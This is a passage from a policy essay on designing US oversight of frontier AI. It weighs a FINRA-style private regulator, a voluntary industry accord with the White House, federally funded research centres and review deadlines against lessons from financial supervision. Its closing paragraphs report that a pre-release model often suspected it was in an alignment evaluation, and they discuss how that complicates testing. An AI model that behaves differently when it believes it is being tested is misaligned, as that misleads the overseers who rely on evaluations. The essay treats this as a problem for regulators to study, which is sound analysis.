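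Thomas also has a political reason for wanting a private board. American presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so a public regulator's findings are likely to reflect the views of whoever is in power. A president could not remove the board's members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. That protection looks valuable given what former officials have said about CAISSI's informal reporting to the White House. But it is incomplete, because the president would control the supervising agency, which would still approve the organisation's rules and budget.

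Foreign models are harder to deal with. Thomas would bar American cloud companies from offering a foreign closed model until the organisation had certified it. For open-weight models, the government supervisor could keep a register of those that had passed tests, and companies using them would have to declare that they had not weakened the safeguards. This might work for businesses but, as Thomas more or less admits, it would do little about an individual who downloads a model at home.

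### From a regulator to a voluntary accord

Thomas first proposed the idea in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called on July 14 for an American-led standards body modelled on FINRA. He wanted it running by the end of the year.

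Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing. Claims Journal carried the story as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), and *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, by 杨 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives more detail. Under the plan, industry would pay for the regulator, which would answer to the SEC, and both technology and financial companies would help set its standards. It was unclear which tests the regulator would run or what the SEC would do.

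In Hassabis's version, independent technical experts would review models under federal oversight, with money and computing power from the industry. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX publicly praised it. Rivals rarely agree on how the government should regulate them, so their support could mean either that the idea is sensible or that they don't expect it to burden them much.

By September, OpenAI said it was developing the idea with Anthropic and Google (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Two weeks later, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report that the three companies planned to set up their own body, although they had first wanted federal oversight. Without a law behind it, such a body would have industry expertise and money but no power over a company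 that refused to join.

The White House then took an even lighter approach. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the four-point accord concentrates on internal controls and independent audits, and concludes that the United States is sticking with self-regulation. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

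The accord is called self-regulation, but it lacks the features that Thomas considers essential, since no company has to join and no agency can overrule the members. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets developers decide how far their own oversight should go. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that it needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to work. Independent audits could still be useful if the auditors published their findings, but a company that both chooses its auditor and sets the audit's scope can easily avoid unfavorable findings.

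### Steele's warning from finance

Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, accepts that AI needs more regulation but doubts that the industry should run it. In *Financial Crises Teach Us...* (2026), he asks who should decide when and how companies deploy AI models. He worries that hurried rules will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. A self-regulatory organisation could be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" (quoted in the Roosevelt Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation*, 2026), but not a substitute for one.

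The 2008 crisis supports his view of voluntary oversight. In 2004 the SEC let the five largest American investment banks use their own models to calculate capital for their brokerage businesses if they opted into a supervision programme. By late September 2008, one of the five had gone bankrupt, two had agreed to sell themselves to commercial banks, and the other two had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman ended the programme, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work."

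That programme is a better argument against the White House accord than against Thomas's plan, because Thomas would make membership compulsory. But self-regulatory organisations have also failed. Madoff had served on the board of governors of FINRA's predecessor, which oversaw his brokerage. The exchanges took about ten years to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that was mainly useful to the SEC. The SEC missed Madoff's fraud too, so neither case proves that a public body would have done better.

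Thomas's main defence against capture is a board on which independent governors outnumber those from industry. But a new governor would need majority support from both groups. This is meant to produce governors whom the industry respects, but it also lets the industry veto anyone it thinks too strict. The government supervisor would have a veto as well, so the most likely appointees are uncontroversial candidates. It would be safer to let the industry comment on independent candidates without being able to block them.

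Another defence is rivalry between developers. Thomas argues that every rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one company will usually want it enforced. This is plausible when a rule mostly hurts one competitor, but it works badly for rules that burden everyone about equally, such as a longer wait before release, because all the members would be better off without them.

Rivalry between companies would also be a less reliable check in AI, because there are fewer of them. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and few could control it. An AI version might start with six members, who would know each other well and could easily agree on mild standards, or on standards that only large companies can meet. Thomas tries to prevent this by letting the government supervisor decide who has to join, but technical rules can keep out a start-up as effectively as membership rules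 can.

High salaries would help the organisation hire good people, though examiners could still hope for jobs at developers. Research on financial regulators is mixed on how much this matters, but an examiner paid $1 million a year has less to gain from moving than a civil servant paid $100,000.

Some critics would rather have a public agency with its own law. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare American technology policy to software whose programmers took shortcuts to meet a deadline. The shortcuts make each new feature harder to add, until the programmers have to stop and rebuild. They argue that the government keeps regulating new technology with laws written for other purposes and industries. On December 2, Ramzanali and Lenhart were still urging Congress to create a new expert agency.

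Thomas anticipates this objection and argues that a new agency is the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up. As a stopgap, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect them from antitrust claims. This would be quick, but it is the kind of shortcut Ramzanali and Lenhart criticize. Whether it is worth taking depends on how soon the dangers arrive. A weak body that opens next year may be better than a good one that opens in five years, unless it leads Congress to think the problem is solved.

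### How private a regulator can be

Conservatives and libertarians worry instead that a private regulator escapes public control. In 2025 the Washington Examiner published an argument that FINRA and similar bodies are unaccountable and should be abolished. But its article *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) concludes that the model may be right for AI, because the industry moves faster than ordinary federal rule-making.

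The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses the history of securities regulation to argue that such a body would not stay private for long. A 1934 law let stock exchanges govern themselves, with the SEC to step in if needed. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun behind the door and hoped never to use it. Self-regulation had gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to approve, change and add to the exchanges' rules. FINRA still does most of the daily oversight of brokers, but the SEC increasingly decides what it may do.

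Constitutional law also requires public officials to keep the final say, because Congress can't give a private group coercive power without public oversight. In a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Blocking a leading AI model could cost its developer billions of dollars, so courts would probably want at least as much review. But each extra approval or appeal slows the organisation, and speed was a main reason for making it private.

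The Cato article proposes splitting the work among several private evaluation bodies, each covering one danger and answering to an agency that already knows the field. The body for hacking might report to the government's cybersecurity agency, and the one for biological risks to the health department. CAISSI would set minimum standards for all of them. The private bodies could test and advise, but a public agency would make any decision to fine a developer or suspend a model, or review it before it took effect.

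Keeping coercive powers with public bodies seems right, and it answers much of Steele's concern. Splitting up the testing is less convincing. Competing bodies might develop better methods, but they would also compete for the same few specialists. A general-purpose model can also be dangerous in several fields at once. For example, it could help plan an attack that combines hacking with biology. Germany's divided supervision of Wirecard's accounts shows the danger of each body assuming that another has the relevant evidence.

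### Research centres as independent assessors

A government that can't pay specialists enough, and doesn't trust the industry to employ them, could turn to federally funded research centres. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using them to check assessments under Executive Order 14409. The United States has used such centres since the 1940s. A university, company or non-profit runs each one under a long contract with a government agency. Examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which works on military technology, and nearly all the Energy Department's national laboratories.

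These centres suit the work partly because they can hire outside the civil service pay scale, and many already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Federal rules give them unusual access to sensitive government and company data, and in return they must avoid conflicts of interest and may not compete with private firms. A developer could therefore show a centre its model with less fear of helping a rival. Hassabis's proposal would also use the national laboratories to help develop tests for hacking and biological threats.

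A second opinion would have helped in some of the financial cases. The ECB found thousands of problems in internal models that national supervisors had already approved, which suggests that new reviewers notice problems earlier ones missed. A centre could provide a second opinion on a secret threshold that only a few officials have seen.

But a centre independent of developers would still depend on the government. The agency that sponsors it decides what work to give it and whether to renew the contract, and an agency that wants to avoid unwelcome findings may not ask for the work that could produce them. A government could reduce this risk by guaranteeing the centre's funding for several years and letting it publish at least its disagreements with officials. A centre also has no power of its own to demand a model or stop a release. As with Britain's skilled-person reports, officials would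 still have to define the question and judge the answer.

### Deadlines that nobody can meet

Most of these proposals involve some kind of review before release, and developers understandably want a time limit. A time limit sets how long the developer must wait, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will do the review. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 may be enough for a well-staffed agency examining one model.

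Suppose a thorough test takes ten specialists 20 working days. An agency with 20 specialists can test two models properly in that time. If four models arrive together, each gets half the testing it needs, but all four developers can still say that the government has reviewed their models. Such a cluster is plausible, since Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on a single day in September 2026.

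A lot therefore depends on what happens when a reviewer runs out of time. If the developer may go ahead, a short-staffed reviewer approves models by default, and the developer has no reason to want a better-staffed one. If the developer has to wait, the delay hurts it, so it has a strong reason to support a larger budget for the reviewer. American drug companies accepted fees in 1992 largely because the money would pay for faster reviews. Making developers wait would also lead them to press for quick approvals, so staff would need protection from their own managers as well as from the industry.

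The Cato article suggests a compromise, with fixed deadlines and a law that settles in advance whether a developer can release a model under temporary safeguards while it appeals. This could work well for a closed model, because the developer can limit who uses it and withdraw it later, but it makes little sense for an open-weight model, since anyone who has downloaded the model can keep it.

### Where the comparison with finance is weak

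All of these proposals assume that AI developers are enough like banks for similar methods to work. In some ways they are not, and the differences affect some lessons much more than others.

Finance has accepted measures of loss and decades of records, while AI has no accepted measure of how dangerous a model is and very little data on serious harm. This weakens the lessons that depend on checking forecasts against results, including much of what the ECB did with internal models. It also makes skilled staff more important, because an oversight body can't rely on a checklist or a contractor without a settled standard. But the contrast is easy to exaggerate, since OFHEO had almost two decades of mortgage data and still drew the wrong conclusions from it.

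AI also changes much faster than banking. American supervisors normally examine a bank every 12 to 18 months, but an AI developer could release several generations of models in that time, so the timetables of bank supervision don't suit AI. The ECB could wait more than a year for staff to take up Heimdall, but an AI test may be obsolete by then. OFHEO's lesson, that a test has to change with its subject, applies even more to AI. A testing body needs people who can rewrite a test within days, which usually means employing them.

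The small number of developers makes permanent teams affordable, but it also makes the lessons from Brazil's early-warning application and European benchmarking less applicable. Both compare a firm with many similar ones, and with six developers, an unusual result may just mean that one company is ahead.

Most leading developers are also American, so other governments' legal powers may be of little use if the US government objects. Those governments need their own experts more, and these experts can learn a lot from public versions and open-weight models without permission.

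Harm from AI may be harder to undo than financial harm. When a bank fails, the government can repay depositors, and supervisors can study what went wrong before the next failure. Nobody can recall a released pathogen or a stolen model. This weakens any approach that relies on learning from disasters, and it strengthens the case for expert staff who can recognise a danger before there is a clear example of it. Those staff would sometimes be wrong, and delaying a harmless model has drawbacks too. The argument applies mainly to the worst cases, because many problems with AI are quite easy to reverse. For example, a developer can change or withdraw a faulty chatbot in hours.

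One difference between testing AI models and examining banks is that a model may recognise the test. Banks can game a stress test, but their loans don't become safer when an examiner looks at them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, but it makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

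Keeping the questions secret helps against a bank, but it is therefore only a partial answer for AI. Testers also need the skill to read a model's reasoning, examine its internal workings and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. Much of the evidence on ordinary use is in the developer's logs, which a testing body can't see unless the developer agrees or the law gives it the kind of access Wills proposes.
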